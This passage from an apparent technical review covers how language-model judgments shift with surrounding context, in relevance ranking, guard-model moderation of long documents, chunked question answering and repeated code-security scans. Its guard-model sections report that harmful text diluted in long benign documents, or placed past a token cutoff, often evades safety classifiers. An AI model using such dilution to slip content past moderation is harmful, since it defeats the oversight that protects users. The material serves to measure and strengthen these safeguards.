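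Normally the first prompt holds the 20 best keyword matches, the second the next 20, and so on. Frohmann and colleagues also tried assigning candidates one at a time to each prompt in turn, so that each prompt contained a mix. This raised the untrained model's nDCG@10 from 0.370 to 0.422. Their explanation is that in the sorted arrangement, a 3 in the first prompt and a 3 in the last stand for different levels of relevance. This would happen if the model spreads its grades over whatever batch it sees, as Llama may have done in the screening study. But mixing left the overlap almost unchanged, at 0.443.

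Frohmann and colleagues also separated the effect of the neighbours' content from that of the prompt's format, using questions that can be answered only by combining two passages. The model scored each passage alone, alone with an answer form for ten passages, with nine unrelated passages of similar length, and with its nine real neighbours. Scoring passages in full batches instead of singly raised nDCG@10 by 0.044. The real neighbours' content contributed +0.048, so comparison helps on this task. The prompt's length and the passage's position contributed +0.003, and the longer answer form −0.008. On ordinary document ranking, scoring a batch in one order was no better than grading items singly. When the model ranked answers to a prompt, batches helped on mathematics (+0.096) and hurt on an adversarial test of preferences (−0.040). These figures measure average quality, not how many individual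 decisions each part of the prompt would flip.

### Training a scorer to ignore order

*Order-consistency training* teaches the model to give a document the same score wherever it stands in the list. At each training step, the model scores the same 20 documents in two random orders. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be a document's two scores, *s̄* their mean and *t* a target score, which by default comes from the untrained model itself. Training minimises the average over the documents of

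(*s*₁ − *t*)² + *λ* · ½[(*s*₁ − *s̄*)² + (*s*₂ − *s̄*)²]

The first term keeps the scores tied to relevance. Without it, the model could minimize the second term by giving every document the same score. The second term's weight, *λ*, was 5 for document ranking. If a document with a target of 1.8 gets 2.0 in one order and 1.0 in the other, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, so nearly all of the loss comes from the gap between the two orders.

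Order-consistency training also made decisions based on the scores more stable. In one test, a second model answered questions from the five highest-scoring passages, and its answer differed between two orders 17.7% of the time after ordinary training and 12.5% after order-consistency training. In another, the scores determined which responses counted as best and worst, a method developers use to create training data for other models. That pair changed 86.9% of the time after ordinary training and still changed 66.1% of the time after order-consistency training.

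An alternative to training is to score every list in ten orders and average the results, which takes ten times as many passes for each query. For the untrained model, this gave an overlap of 0.707, well below the 0.835 that the trained scorer reached in one pass. Averaging was slightly better for the response pairs, with a flip rate of 63.6%. Averaging over ten orders also helped the trained scorer, raising its overlap to 0.95.

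Some of the stability carried over to changes the model had not seen in training. When Frohmann and colleagues replaced one of the 100 candidates, the top ten among the other 99 changed for 65% of queries after ordinary training and for 36% after order-consistency training. But the model remained sensitive to renaming the document labels. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so customers of a closed model cannot apply it themselves.

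The trained scorer is still not separable. A document's average score over ten orders differed from its score when graded alone by 0.23 standard deviations on average. The gap was 0.52 for the untrained model, and most of the drop came from training on shuffled lists, which reduced it to about 0.25 without the consistency penalty. The penalty compares a document's scores only between orders of the same batch, so it doesn't push them towards the score from single-item grading.

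## Long documents judged in parts

A sentence in a long document is also surrounded by other sentences. A moderation system can show a model the whole document, or split it and have the model judge each part separately. The two approaches lead to different mistakes. Anyone who uses a model to summarize long documents or answer questions about them faces the same choice.

### Harmful sentences alone and in a list

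*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested three small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, on finding hateful, offensive or toxic sentences in social-media posts and Wikipedia comments. In one setting, the prompt contained a single sentence and the model answered yes or no. In the other, the prompt contained a numbered list of randomly chosen sentences and the model returned the numbers of the harmful ones. The lists were 600 to 6,000 tokens long in the main tests.

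When the models judged sentences alone, they caught 71–98% of the harmful ones, but only 28–59% of the sentences they flagged were harmful. In the toxicity data, for example, 108 of every 1,000 comments were toxic. Llama flagged 106 of these, along with 269 harmless comments.

When the sentences were in a list, the models caught fewer of the harmful ones, but the share they flagged was closer to the true share. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list helps a model estimate how many sentences are harmful but not identify which ones. Suppose 25 of 100 sentences are harmful and a model flags 25, of which 15 are harmful. The flagged share is right, but the model has missed ten harmful sentences and flagged ten harmless ones.

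Which setting is better depends on how the flags are used. If staff check every flag, a moderator may accept many false alarms to miss very little, which favours judging sentences one at a time. If the system deletes posts automatically, false alarms do more harm. The share of harmful sentences matters as well. When it was 5–10%, Llama's overall scores on hateful and offensive sentences were slightly better with lists, presumably because most sentences were harmless and false alarms lowered the scores most. When it was 25% or more, Llama scored better with single sentences.

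Putting a sentence in a list changes the answer format as well as the surrounding text. A model that judges a single sentence has to answer yes or no, but when it judges a list, any sentence it overlooks counts as harmless. Ghorbanpour and Fraser did not test a one-sentence list, so part of the drop in detection could come from the answer format.

In lists of 1,500 tokens, with a quarter of the sentences harmful, the models generally did best when the harmful sentences were in the first third and worst when they were in the last. Mistral, however, did slightly better when they were in the middle on two of the three datasets. The models found open abuse more easily than implied abuse, both in lists and in single sentences. On a balanced set of single sentences, Qwen caught 87% of the openly offensive ones and 59% of the implicitly offensive ones.

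Ghorbanpour and Fraser then kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones. The models caught fewer of the harmful sentences, and a smaller share of their flags was correct. The share of correct flags fell partly because a model that wrongly flags one harmless sentence in ten would raise more false alarms when there are more harmless sentences. That doesn't explain why the models missed more harmful sentences, which is an example of *dilution*, where a model becomes less likely to detect a harmful passage when it sits in more harmless text.

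### Dilution in guard models

Many chatbots rely on a *guard model*, a smaller model that screens users' prompts and the chatbot's replies. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 13 guard models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. The researchers surrounded harmful and harmless passages with neutral Wikipedia text, making documents of up to 32,768 words, and asked each guard for one verdict on the whole document. The table shows the share of harmful documents that each of several guards caught.

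| Guard | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (strict) | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 55.5% | 25.1% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

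The average over all 13 fell from 76% to 25%. Verdicts on harmless texts hardly changed on average, so the errors mainly make a longer document more likely to pass. Some of the misses are formatting failures. At the greatest length, WildGuard's output was unreadable for 40% of the texts, and Chen and colleagues counted those as wrong.

The largest guard model lost the fewest points, but Llama Guard 4, the second largest, lost 48, so size alone does not explain the differences. None of the 13 is close to the frontier, and a frontier model might lose much less.

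To test whether length alone makes harmful text harder to detect, Chen and colleagues filled the long texts with copies of the harmful passage instead of diluting it with Wikipedia text. The guards' detection rate fell from 85% to 68%, a much smaller drop than with Wikipedia text. Length alone therefore lowers detection, but dilution lowers it more.

In another test, Chen and colleagues gave six guard models the same long texts both in full and with everything hidden except the harmful passage and the instructions. The guards caught 47.8% of the harmful passages in the full texts and 70.2% with the rest hidden, so the surrounding text changed at least 22% of the decisions.

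The likely mechanism is attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next computation. The weights add up to one, so added words leave less for the harmful passage. From the shortest to the longest texts, the passage's share fell by a factor of three to five, and the model's preference for "unsafe" over "safe" shrank with it. Chen and colleagues multiplied the attention on the passage by eight in the 5% of components that give it the most weight, but detection rose by only 6.4 points, so those components seem to account for only part of the loss.

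Detection was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher when the surrounding Wikipedia text was on a similar topic to the passage than when it was random. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the guard sensitive to the subject. Detection fell with other kinds of text too, by 33 to 41 points in conversations, computer code and Chinese text.

### Screening chunk by chunk

If the problem is dilution, smaller pieces should help. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, tested this with 94 machine-written hateful passages. A guard screened each text before an AI assistant translated it, and the researchers counted how often a harmful translation came out. These are the results with GPT-5.2 as the assistant:

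| Guard | Passage screened alone | Longer text screened whole | Longer text screened in chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5.3% | 89.4% | 34.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0% | 95.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 75.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0% | 5.3% | 1.1% |

Splitting the texts into chunks of at most 300 words removed most of the failures. The failure rates understate how often the guards missed a harmful passage, because the assistant can still refuse to translate a passage that the guard missed. Llama Guard 3 screened the same longer texts for every assistant, but GPT-5.2 produced a harmful translation 75.5% of the time and Gemma, an older Google model, did so 9.6% of the time. The guard must therefore have missed the harmful content in at least 75.5% of cases, even though few harmful translations came out with Gemma.

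OpenAI's Moderation API did much better than the other guards, but Chu and colleagues had used it to select the passages, so it was bound to catch nearly all of them when it screened them alone. That selection may also explain part of its advantage on the longer texts. Every text in the test contained a harmful passage, so the results cannot show how many harmless documents chunking would block.

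Chen and colleagues measured both kinds of error. They cut each text into non-overlapping pieces and flagged the whole text if the guard flagged any piece. Under this rule, each extra piece gives a harmless document another chance of a false alarm. The table shows the average F1 of six guards, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Length of the text | Judged whole | In 128-word chunks |
|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 82.7 | 81.9 |
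| 1,024 words | 73.8 | 79.9 |
| 4,096 words | 59.8 | 79.8 |
| 32,768 words | 40.2 | 77.4 |

Chunk size made little difference. On the longest texts, sizes from 64 to 512 words all scored between 76 and 78. Guards that already performed well on long texts gained almost nothing from chunking. PolyGuard's average change over five benchmarks was −0.1 points.

When Chen and colleagues chose the best chunk size for each guard and length, F1 rose from 65 to 82 across all lengths, but the share of harmless texts that the guards flagged also rose, from 17% to 29%. The increase in false alarms is hard to see in F1 because 58% of the test texts were harmful, far more than on most real platforms. If only 100 of 10,000 documents were harmful, the same rates would produce about 2,900 false alarms instead of 1,700.

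Chen and colleagues also tried an alternative that leaves the text whole and sharpens the attention of the components that focus on harmful passages. It improved scores on the five benchmarks by an average of 13 points, compared with 22 for chunking, and took little more computation than a single request. It requires access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed moderation service cannot use it.

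A model that judges each chunk separately cannot find harm that no single chunk contains. *AprielGuard* (2025), which describes a moderation model, notes that many risks emerge only across a long document or conversation, such as gradual manipulation. A model would correctly judge a chunk harmless if it held only one friendly message from such a conversation.

### Text that the model never reads

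Some guards miss harmful text because it never reaches the model. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) describes one such guard, kNNGuard, which compares a prompt with 50 harmful and 50 harmless reference examples in two ways. One comparison uses a small model that cuts the text off after 256 tokens, so a threat on the second page cannot affect that comparison. The other uses a language model's internal state at the last token, which has to represent the whole document.

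On texts of more than 1,000 tokens, the second comparison's AUROC for harmful content fell from 0.742 to 0.554, where 0.5 is chance. It rose to 0.828 with separate reference examples for long texts and readings from several points in the document. That is higher than the original score on short texts, so the reference examples probably did more than counter dilution.

Chunking avoids such limits only if the chunks fit, but software often measures chunks in characters while the limit is in tokens. In *ChunkRank*, Nautiyal, Bhatt and Nautiyal (2026) cut 500 long English documents into chunks meant to hold at most 6,000 tokens. Two popular tools that count characters made about 0.6% of the chunks too long, the worst by 23%. The error is much larger in some other languages, such as Japanese, where a chunk with enough characters for 6,000 tokens of English would hold about 20,000 tokens. If the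 software drops the excess without warning, a moderation system could approve a document that the model has only partly read.

Counting tokens solves this only if the count uses the right model's tokenizer. *ChunkRank* is also a software library that looks up each model's limit and counts tokens, but for 41 of its 90 models it approximates the count with an OpenAI tokenizer. For English text, the approximation is up to 11.3% too low where the true count is known. In a chunk of 128,000 tokens, an error that large is about 14,000 tokens, far more than the 512 to 1,024 that the library keeps in reserve.

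### Answers that depend on several chunks

*LLM×MapReduce*, by Zhou and colleagues, presents a method that runs a model on each chunk of a document and then merges the results. The paper describes two ways that splitting a document loses information. In *inter-chunk dependency*, the evidence for an answer is spread over several chunks. In *inter-chunk conflict*, different chunks lead to different answers.

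Nautiyal and colleagues measured the first loss by asking Claude Haiku 4.5 questions about documents, either in a single request or one chunk at a time. When the model worked in chunks, they took the first non-empty answer. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Questions | Whole document | In chunks |
|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions, one passage needed | 35.0% | 36.0% |
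| TriviaQA, one passage needed | 57.0% | 59.0% |
| HotpotQA, several passages needed | 55.1% | 34.6% |

The first two results, on 100 questions each, are ties in accuracy, though the individual answers may still differ. The third is a clear loss, but the documents averaged only 1,300 tokens, and Nautiyal and colleagues had deliberately cut them into very small pieces of 256 tokens.

Each NaturalQuestions question can be answered from a single passage, but for 70 of the 100 documents, more than one chunk produced an answer. These answers could conflict, though some may agree. On TriviaQA, choosing the best answer from any chunk would have raised the score from 59% to 68%. In about one case in eleven, therefore, Haiku had found the right answer in one chunk but the system returned an answer from another.

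### Notes and confidence scores

Zhou and colleagues try to reduce both losses by having the model write a structured note on each chunk. It contains the relevant facts, the reasoning, an answer and a confidence score out of 5. In an invented example, a user asks when a lease ends, and the file takes up three chunks:

| Chunk | Facts | Reasoning | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The lease starts on 1 March 2024. | The length is in the schedule. | Unknown | 1 |
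| Tenant's letter | The tenant plans to leave in December 2025. | Tenants usually leave when a lease ends. | December 2025 | 3 |
| Schedule | The lease lasts three years. | The start date is in the contract. | Three years after the start | 4 |

If the reduce step received only the answers from the chunks, it would have one date, December 2025, and would probably choose it. With the notes, it can add three years to the start date and get the end of February 2027. The notes also show that the letter's date is a guess. The method still depends on what the model writes down. If the model finds nothing relevant in a chunk, it writes "NO INFORMATION" and the reduce step ignores that chunk. If it had done this for the contract, the reduce step would not have had the start date.

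The confidence scores have to mean the same thing in every chunk, which is hard because the model writes each note in a separate window. Zhou and colleagues therefore put the same worked examples in every prompt. A claim that the text states outright gets 5, a plausible inference gets about 3, and a claim unrelated to the text gets 0. Frohmann and colleagues suspected a similar inconsistency in relevance grades from different prompts.

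These scores measure how well a chunk supports its answer, not whether the answer is right for the whole document. Suppose another chunk comes from an outdated draft that says the lease ends in December 2025. A model that sees only that chunk would be right to give the date a 5, and the wrong answer would then have the highest score.

Zhou and colleagues tested the parts of their method with Llama 3 70B:

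| Task | Full method | Without the scoring examples | Without scoring examples or structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a fact | 99.6 | 96.0 | 97.1 |
| Understanding English text | 41.2 | 39.2 | 25.9 |
| Finding a bug in code | 62.9 | 58.1 | 46.5 |
| Finding a number in a list | 91.4 | 90.0 | 56.0 |

Most of the benefit seems to come from the notes, except for simple retrieval, where there is little to combine. No run removes the notes alone, so we can't tell from the table how much they contribute when the scoring examples are in place. The losses from removing the examples are mostly small, between 1.4 and 4.8 points, and the model ran at a temperature of 0.7, so chance may explain part of them. Zhou and colleagues report only final scores, not how many conflicts arose or how many the reduce step settled correctly.

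How a system combines the results from each chunk can matter more than the decision to split the document. With the same Llama model, the full method averaged 68.7 over nine tasks from a long-text benchmark. LongAgent, an earlier system that groups the chunks' answers and picks a representative of each group at random, averaged 53.8. Chain-of-Agents, which reads the chunks in order and keeps a running summary, averaged 16.0.

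*ToM* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) changes which notes the model combines first. It arranges a document as a tree of headings and subheadings, groups sections with similar content under a common summary, and has the model merge notes from the bottom up. In the lease example, the contract and the schedule might be in one branch, so the model would settle the end date before considering the letter. On multiple-choice questions about texts averaging 184,000 tokens, each of five models gave 4 to 13 more correct answers per 100 with ToM than with LongAgent. ToM can also drop chunks that look irrelevant before it builds the tree, so the gains may come partly from reading less and partly from resolving conflicts better.

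### Splitting a document of more than 100 pages

*An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (Ak, Mohta and colleagues, 2026) tested chunking on documents that contain charts, tables and figures as well as text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the pages as images and answered 817 questions about 115 documents of at least 100 pages. The API accepts at most 100 images per request, so sending a whole document in a single request meant merging several pages into one image at a lower resolution. Chunks of up to 100 pages avoided the merging but scored 0.193, compared with 0.204 for the single request.

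Splitting the documents therefore made almost no difference. Sonnet scored 0.444 on documents under 100 pages, but those were different documents with different questions, so the gap between 0.444 and 0.193 does not measure how much splitting lowers the score.

Ak and colleagues conclude that most of the difficulty comes from giving a model whole documents of this length as images, but two of their other results suggest a narrower explanation. Sonnet's accuracy with page images already drops sharply beyond about 50 pages. The documents averaged 121 pages and a typical one was split into just two chunks, so the chunks were probably still too long to help. When a locally run model received every page as a separate image, its accuracy varied by no more than five points with document length, which suggests a weakness of Sonnet or its interface more than of whole documents in general.

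Sending the model only relevant pages worked much better. On the full set of 2,325 questions, which includes shorter documents, Sonnet scored 0.644 when a search step chose five pages and 0.659 when the model looked up pages itself. Both methods were about as accurate on long documents as on short ones. They avoid most conflicts between chunks because the model sees the chosen evidence together, but a page that the search misses can't affect the answer.

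### Merged summaries and overlapping chunks

A summary of a long document has to combine summaries of its parts, which can contradict each other even when each is accurate. For example, chapter 3 of a novel may report that a captain has drowned, and chapter 9 may reveal that he survived. A merged summary that kept both statements but dropped the order of events would describe the captain as both dead and alive.

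Zhou and colleagues used a benchmark that includes a task of this kind, summarizing long English books. Qwen2-72B scored 31.9 when it read each book whole and 32.4 with *LLM×MapReduce*. With Llama 3 70B, the method scored 30.6, while Chain-of-Agents scored 10.1 and LongAgent 2.2. The score measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary and does not count contradictions, so a summary with the mistake about the drowned captain could score almost as well as a correct one.

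None of these experiments compares a model's verdicts on the same passage in two overlapping chunks. Chen and colleagues' chunks do not overlap. In the *ChunkRank* tests on NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA, each chunk shares 64 tokens with the next, but Nautiyal and colleagues score only the answer the system finally selects. To measure the flip rate directly, a developer could have a model judge each paragraph in a set of documents twice, moving every chunk boundary by half a chunk the second time. The comparison would cover only the paragraphs that fall wholly inside a chunk both times. Repeating the first run unchanged would provide a baseline flip rate.

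## Repeated reviews of the same code

A model that reviews a program for bugs gives many verdicts at once, because any code it does not flag counts as safe. Two reviews can therefore disagree about any part of the program. Several groups have measured how often they do by repeating the same review on unchanged code.

### Five identical scans of ten small projects

In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had Claude models look for security holes in ten small JavaScript web applications. They ran Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, each at both medium and high effort, and Opus 4.7 at maximum effort, scanning every application five times per configuration with the same prompt. They then compared the results with 44 findings from Snyk Code, a conventional scanner that gives the same output every time. The researchers all work for Snyk, which sells Snyk Code. They acknowledge that the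 scanner's perfect score in the benchmark means only that it reproduces its own findings.

The models' findings matched the reference set in 158 cases and did not in 161, counting each configuration separately. Of the matched findings, 134 (85%) appeared in all five runs. Of the unmatched findings, 80 appeared in only one run, 24 in two, 23 in three, 12 in four and 22 in all five.

Half of the distinct unmatched findings appeared in only one run, but these one-offs make up less than half of any single report, because a finding that recurs in every run is reported five times. One run of all five configurations produced an average of 71 unmatched findings, of which 16 appeared in no other run. A second run would repeat about 54% of the 71, compared with at least 85% of the matched findings.

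| Configuration | Unmatched findings | Of these, in one run only | Matched findings in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, medium | 5 | 0 | 25 of 25 |
| Opus 4.6, high | 6 | 1 | 25 of 26 |
| Opus 4.7, maximum | 36 | 17 | 26 of 35 |
| Sonnet 4.6, medium | 60 | 37 | 29 of 36 |
| Sonnet 4.6, high | 54 | 25 | 29 of 36 |

The two most stable configurations also reported the fewest findings. Opus 4.6 found about 68% of the reference findings per run, and Sonnet 4.6 found about 81%. Opus 4.7 at maximum effort cost 5.7 times as much per session as Opus 4.6 at medium effort, but its results were no more stable.

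A finding can appear in every run and still be wrong. In *SQL injection*, an attacker types database commands into a form and the program passes them to its database. One test project inserts a user name into a database command and sends the result to a function called dbQuery. All 25 runs reported SQL injection, but dbQuery only logs the text and returns an empty list, so there is no database to attack. In another project, all 25 runs reported SQL injection in a function that deletes an entry from a to-do list. That function does pass unchecked text to a database. The finding counted as unmatched because Snyk Code had not reported it, but Tal and colleagues think it is probably a real flaw that their product missed.

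A model can also miss the same flaws in every run. In the largest project, Opus 4.6 at high effort got the same score in all five runs, and each time it missed every place where an attacker could reach files outside the intended folder.

### Deciding whether two findings are the same bug

These counts depend on how the researchers decide that two runs have found the same bug. For Tal and colleagues, a finding only needed the right type of flaw to match the reference set. They treated two unmatched findings as the same if the type of flaw, file and line were all the same.

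Suppose the model reports the same flaw in all five runs. Three of the reports cite line 40, where the program reads the user's input, and two cite line 52, where it builds the database command. If the flaw is in the reference set, the reports count as one finding that appeared in all five runs. Otherwise, they count as two findings, one in three runs and the other in two. Unmatched findings would therefore look less stable even if the model were equally consistent about both groups. This difference in counting may explain some of the gap between the 85% and 14% of findings that appeared in all five runs.

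The looser rule can also make a model look more consistent than it is. If one run reports a file-access flaw in the upload code and the next reports one in the download code, both runs can get credit for the same reference finding.

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for code review, uses a language model as a judge to decide which issues from a known list a review has identified. On a sample of 100 reviews, three people and three versions of this judge mostly agreed, with chance-corrected agreement scores between 0.71 and 0.87 for each pair. Matching a review against a fixed list is probably easier than comparing two reports with each other, as Cloudflare's agent does.

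### One known bug in each of four plugins

Matching is also easier when there is only one bug to look for. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel et al., 2026) tested six models on four plugins for WordPress, a program for building websites. Each plugin had one publicly known vulnerability. The researchers used five prompts, ranging from little more than "Find vuln." to a detailed four-step procedure, and ran every combination three times. Two researchers then checked the 360 reports for the known vulnerability. Each single-run percentage below is based on 20 attempts.

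| Model | Found in run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Same result in all three runs | Flip rate between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 70% | 65% | 75% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 50% | 45% | 95% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 50% | 45% | 85% | 10% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 50% | 35% | 60% | 75% | 17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35% | 35% | 35% | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 35% | 30% | 45% | 50% | 33% |

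Each flip rate is two thirds of the share of split results in the column before it, because when three runs split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree.

No model was fully consistent. Qwen 3.5 found the vulnerability in exactly 7 of 20 attempts each time, yet half of its results changed between runs, which shows again that a steady score can hide flips. These rates are rough because there were only four vulnerabilities. Usage limits also spread the experiment over several weeks, so changes to the companies' services could have caused some of the differences.

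One plugin, Responsive Lightbox, inflates the models' consistency scores. The models missed its vulnerability in all 90 attempts, and failing every time counts as consistent. Without this plugin, the share of consistent results falls to 93% for Gemini, 80% for GPT-5.4, 67% for Claude and MiniMax, and 33% for the two Qwen models.

The code first makes a visitor's text safe to display, but a later step rearranges the text, which can make it dangerous again. According to the logs, the models that examined this code took the first step as proof that it was safe. Neef and colleagues recommend running a scan several times, but that doesn't help when a model makes the same mistake every time. The vulnerability also requires a setting that is off by default, which may have led some models to skip the code.

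### Scans that judge a fixed list of places

In both experiments, the model also decided where to look, so if a bug is missing from a report, the model may have judged the code safe or never considered it. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a scanner that instead uses ordinary software to list every place where one of its rules might apply, such as a call that runs a system command. A language model then judges these places in small groups, each covering one rule and one file.

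Ten identical scans of an old version of Pillow, a Python library for images, produced between 125 and 147 findings each, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. Of the findings that rested on several separate judgments by the model, 73.0% appeared in all ten scans, compared with 15.8% of those that rested on a single judgment.

Repeating the scan also uncovered more real bugs. A typical scan found one of five known bugs, while the ten scans together found four. Three scans recovered 75.8% of everything the ten reported, and five recovered 85.7%. These percentages include any false alarms, which also accumulate with each scan.

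Verdicts on a whole change vary as well. In *VeeReview* (2026), Qwen3 32B scored 19 *pull requests* (proposed changes to a program) three times each under identical conditions. Only 5 received the same overall score all three times. The scores did not consistently rise or fall, so an average over many pull requests might be steadier than the individual scores, but 19 is too few to be sure.

### Merging several reviews into one

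Zeng and colleagues tried to make use of this variation. Their benchmark contains 1,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects. In half of them, human reviewers had raised a total of about 950 issues that the programmers then fixed. The other half had no such issues, so any comment on them counts as a false alarm.

One model reviewed the same code five times, and only 27 of the issues it correctly identified appeared in all five reviews. Every model that Zeng and colleagues tested with their best review tool found at least 8% of the benchmark's issues, or about 80, in a single review. If the 27 issues come from the whole benchmark, at most about a third of the correct findings in a typical review appeared in all five.

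The *Multi-Review* method produces several independent reviews of a pull request and puts them into one prompt. A language model then writes a single report from them, with instructions to keep the valid points and discard the mistakes.

A single review by Gemini 2.5 Flash found 13.9% of the known issues (its *recall*), and 16.9% of its comments were correct (its *precision*). Merging ten reviews raised recall to 30.4%. Precision, calculated from recall and the F1 score, stayed at about 17%. Over the whole benchmark, issues found therefore rose from about 130 to 290, and false alarms from about 650 to 1,400. Some of those false alarms may be real bugs that the human reviewers missed, although Zeng and colleagues removed pull requests where a later fix revealed such a bug.

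Most of the improvement came from the first few reviews. F1 was 15.3 for one review, 20.5 for five and 21.9 for ten, while the cost grew in proportion to the number of reviews. Zeng and colleagues therefore suggest five. Five merged reviews by Flash scored slightly higher than one review by the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (19.4) and cost about a third less. Merging five reviews by Pro raised its score to 23.8.

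Merging reviews improved F1 whether they came from one model or several. A single model's reviews can be about as varied as those of different models, even though different models should have different blind spots. In a separate comparison, five runs of one model had 27 correctly identified issues in common, fewer than the 36 that different models shared. This comparison is rough, since the number of shared issues can only shrink as more reviews are added.

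The merging prompt also contains a batch of findings, so whether the model keeps one may depend on the others and their order. Merging the same reviews in a different order would show how large this effect is.

### Bugbot's eight shuffled passes

The early version of Cursor's Bugbot was more selective in combining its eight shuffled passes over a pull request. According to the company's description, which *Bug bot efficiency* quotes, the system grouped similar bugs and dropped any bug that only one pass had found. Cursor called this "majority voting", although two passes out of eight were enough to keep a bug. The system then merged each remaining group into one description and filtered out unwanted categories, such as compiler warnings. A second model, the validator, checked the rest for false alarms. Finally, the system removed any bug that Bugbot had already posted after an earlier run.

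When review passes shuffle the order of the files, their results differ partly by chance and partly because of the order, and the votes alone don't show how much each contributes. Suppose a model finds a certain bug 90% of the time when the faulty file comes first and 10% of the time when it comes last, and that these two orders are equally common. Over many passes, the model finds the bug half the time, as it would if its chance were 50% in every order.

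Repeating the review in a fixed order distinguishes these cases. Two such runs would disagree 18% of the time about the first bug and 50% of the time about the second. A developer who wants to measure both effects therefore needs fixed-order runs as well as shuffled ones.

Cursor later replaced the fixed sequence of steps with an agent that examines the change, calls tools and decides where to investigate further. According to *Building a better Bugbot*, a summary of a company post on Cursor's forum, Cursor's earlier prompts tried to restrain the model. Its prompts now encourage the model to pursue anything suspicious, and Cursor relies on tools and validation to limit false alarms.

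Cursor measures success by the *resolution rate*, the share of reported bugs that programmers fix before they merge the change. It says about 40 major experiments raised this rate from about 52% to over 70%, and it later reported 78% for 50,310 public pull requests. These are Cursor's own figures, and a language model decides whether the programmer has fixed each bug. The rate also excludes bugs that Bugbot misses, and it cannot show whether a second run would report the same bugs.

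Some customers found that a single Bugbot review missed bugs. In *Bugbot doesn't catch all issues on first pass*, one user describes three rounds of fixes for bugs that had all been in the original code. In *Re-run inconsistency with BugBot, any update?*, another reports that some changes needed 19 to 30 runs. This user's team trusted the findings but could not base a review policy on a run that found nothing. These reports are anecdotes, and programmers usually changed the code between runs, so those changes, as well as chance, could have altered the results.

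A reply to the second user mostly blames randomness, but adds that a language model asked for ten problems will find ten, and will find another ten if asked again. If so, some later findings may be minor points that the model reports after the more important ones are gone. Smale, Volkov and Zhao (2026) explain in *Bugbot is now over 3x faster, 22% cheaper* that Bugbot by default reviews the whole pull request again after each change and can raise new issues in code it had already approved. Customers can now limit each review to new changes, which avoids these late issues but also prevents Bugbot from finding bugs it missed earlier.

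### Functions that depend on their callers

When an agent chooses what to read, its verdicts can also differ because each run may put different code into its context window. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* gives the example of a function that divides by a number from its caller, which is a bug only if some caller can pass zero. One run might read a caller that can pass zero and report a bug, while another reads only callers that can't and reports nothing. The second run's verdict is wrong about the program but reasonable given the code it read.

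The paper estimates that more than 90% of the functions in the most popular datasets for testing vulnerability detectors cannot be judged without further context. These include functions labelled safe, many of which would be vulnerable if the wrong caller existed. Even so, in 88% of the 81 research papers it surveyed, detectors had to judge the function alone. Simple programs that only counted words scored about as well on these datasets as leading detectors, so a high score does not show that a detector understands the code.

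Li and colleagues address the missing context by letting the model request the code it needs. One of their examples is a function in PJSIP, a library for internet calls, that reads the next character of a text without checking whether the text has ended. To tell whether this is dangerous, the model needs to see one type definition and one caller. Two runs may still disagree if they request different code. A developer can measure how much this matters by recording what one run reads and giving the same material to the model several times. Any remaining disagreement comes from how the model judges the code.

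A model can also misjudge code even when the relevant context is available. Zeng and colleagues examined 100 false alarms about program behavior and attributed 48 to failures to consider the surrounding code. In one, the model warned that a value might have the wrong type, although the same pull request had created it with the right one. The Claude models likewise reported SQL injection in all 25 runs, although the harmless dbQuery function was in the project they scanned.

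## Rules for combining verdicts, and what each hides

A system that judges something in several windows usually has to return one result, and its rule for combining the verdicts determines what users learn about the individual ones. Suppose a model scores ten windows for harm from 0 to 1, and the system flags scores of 0.5 or more. One window gets 0.9 and the other nine get 0.05. If the windows are ten chunks of a letter, the 0.9 may come from the only chunk that contains a threat, and the nine low scores are no evidence against it. If the windows all contain the same comment, each time with different comments around it, the 0.9 looks like a fluke. The scores are identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only the scores returns the same result for both and can't be right each time.

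| Rule | Result here | What the result reports | What it erases | How it tends to err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Flag | At least one window had a flag | Whether one or all ten did | False alarms |
| All | No flag | At least one window had no flag | Whether one or all ten had none | Misses |
| Majority | No flag | The more common decision | Whether the vote was 9–1 or 6–4 | Misses harm found in few windows |
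| Mean | 0.135 | The average score | How far apart the scores were | Misses harm found in few windows |
| Maximum | 0.9 | The highest score | The other nine scores | Scores that are too high |
| Last | 0.05, or 0.9 if the high score is last | The final window's score | All earlier scores | Misses early evidence |
| First non-empty answer | 0.05, or 0.9 if the high score is first | The earliest answer | All later answers | Misses late evidence |
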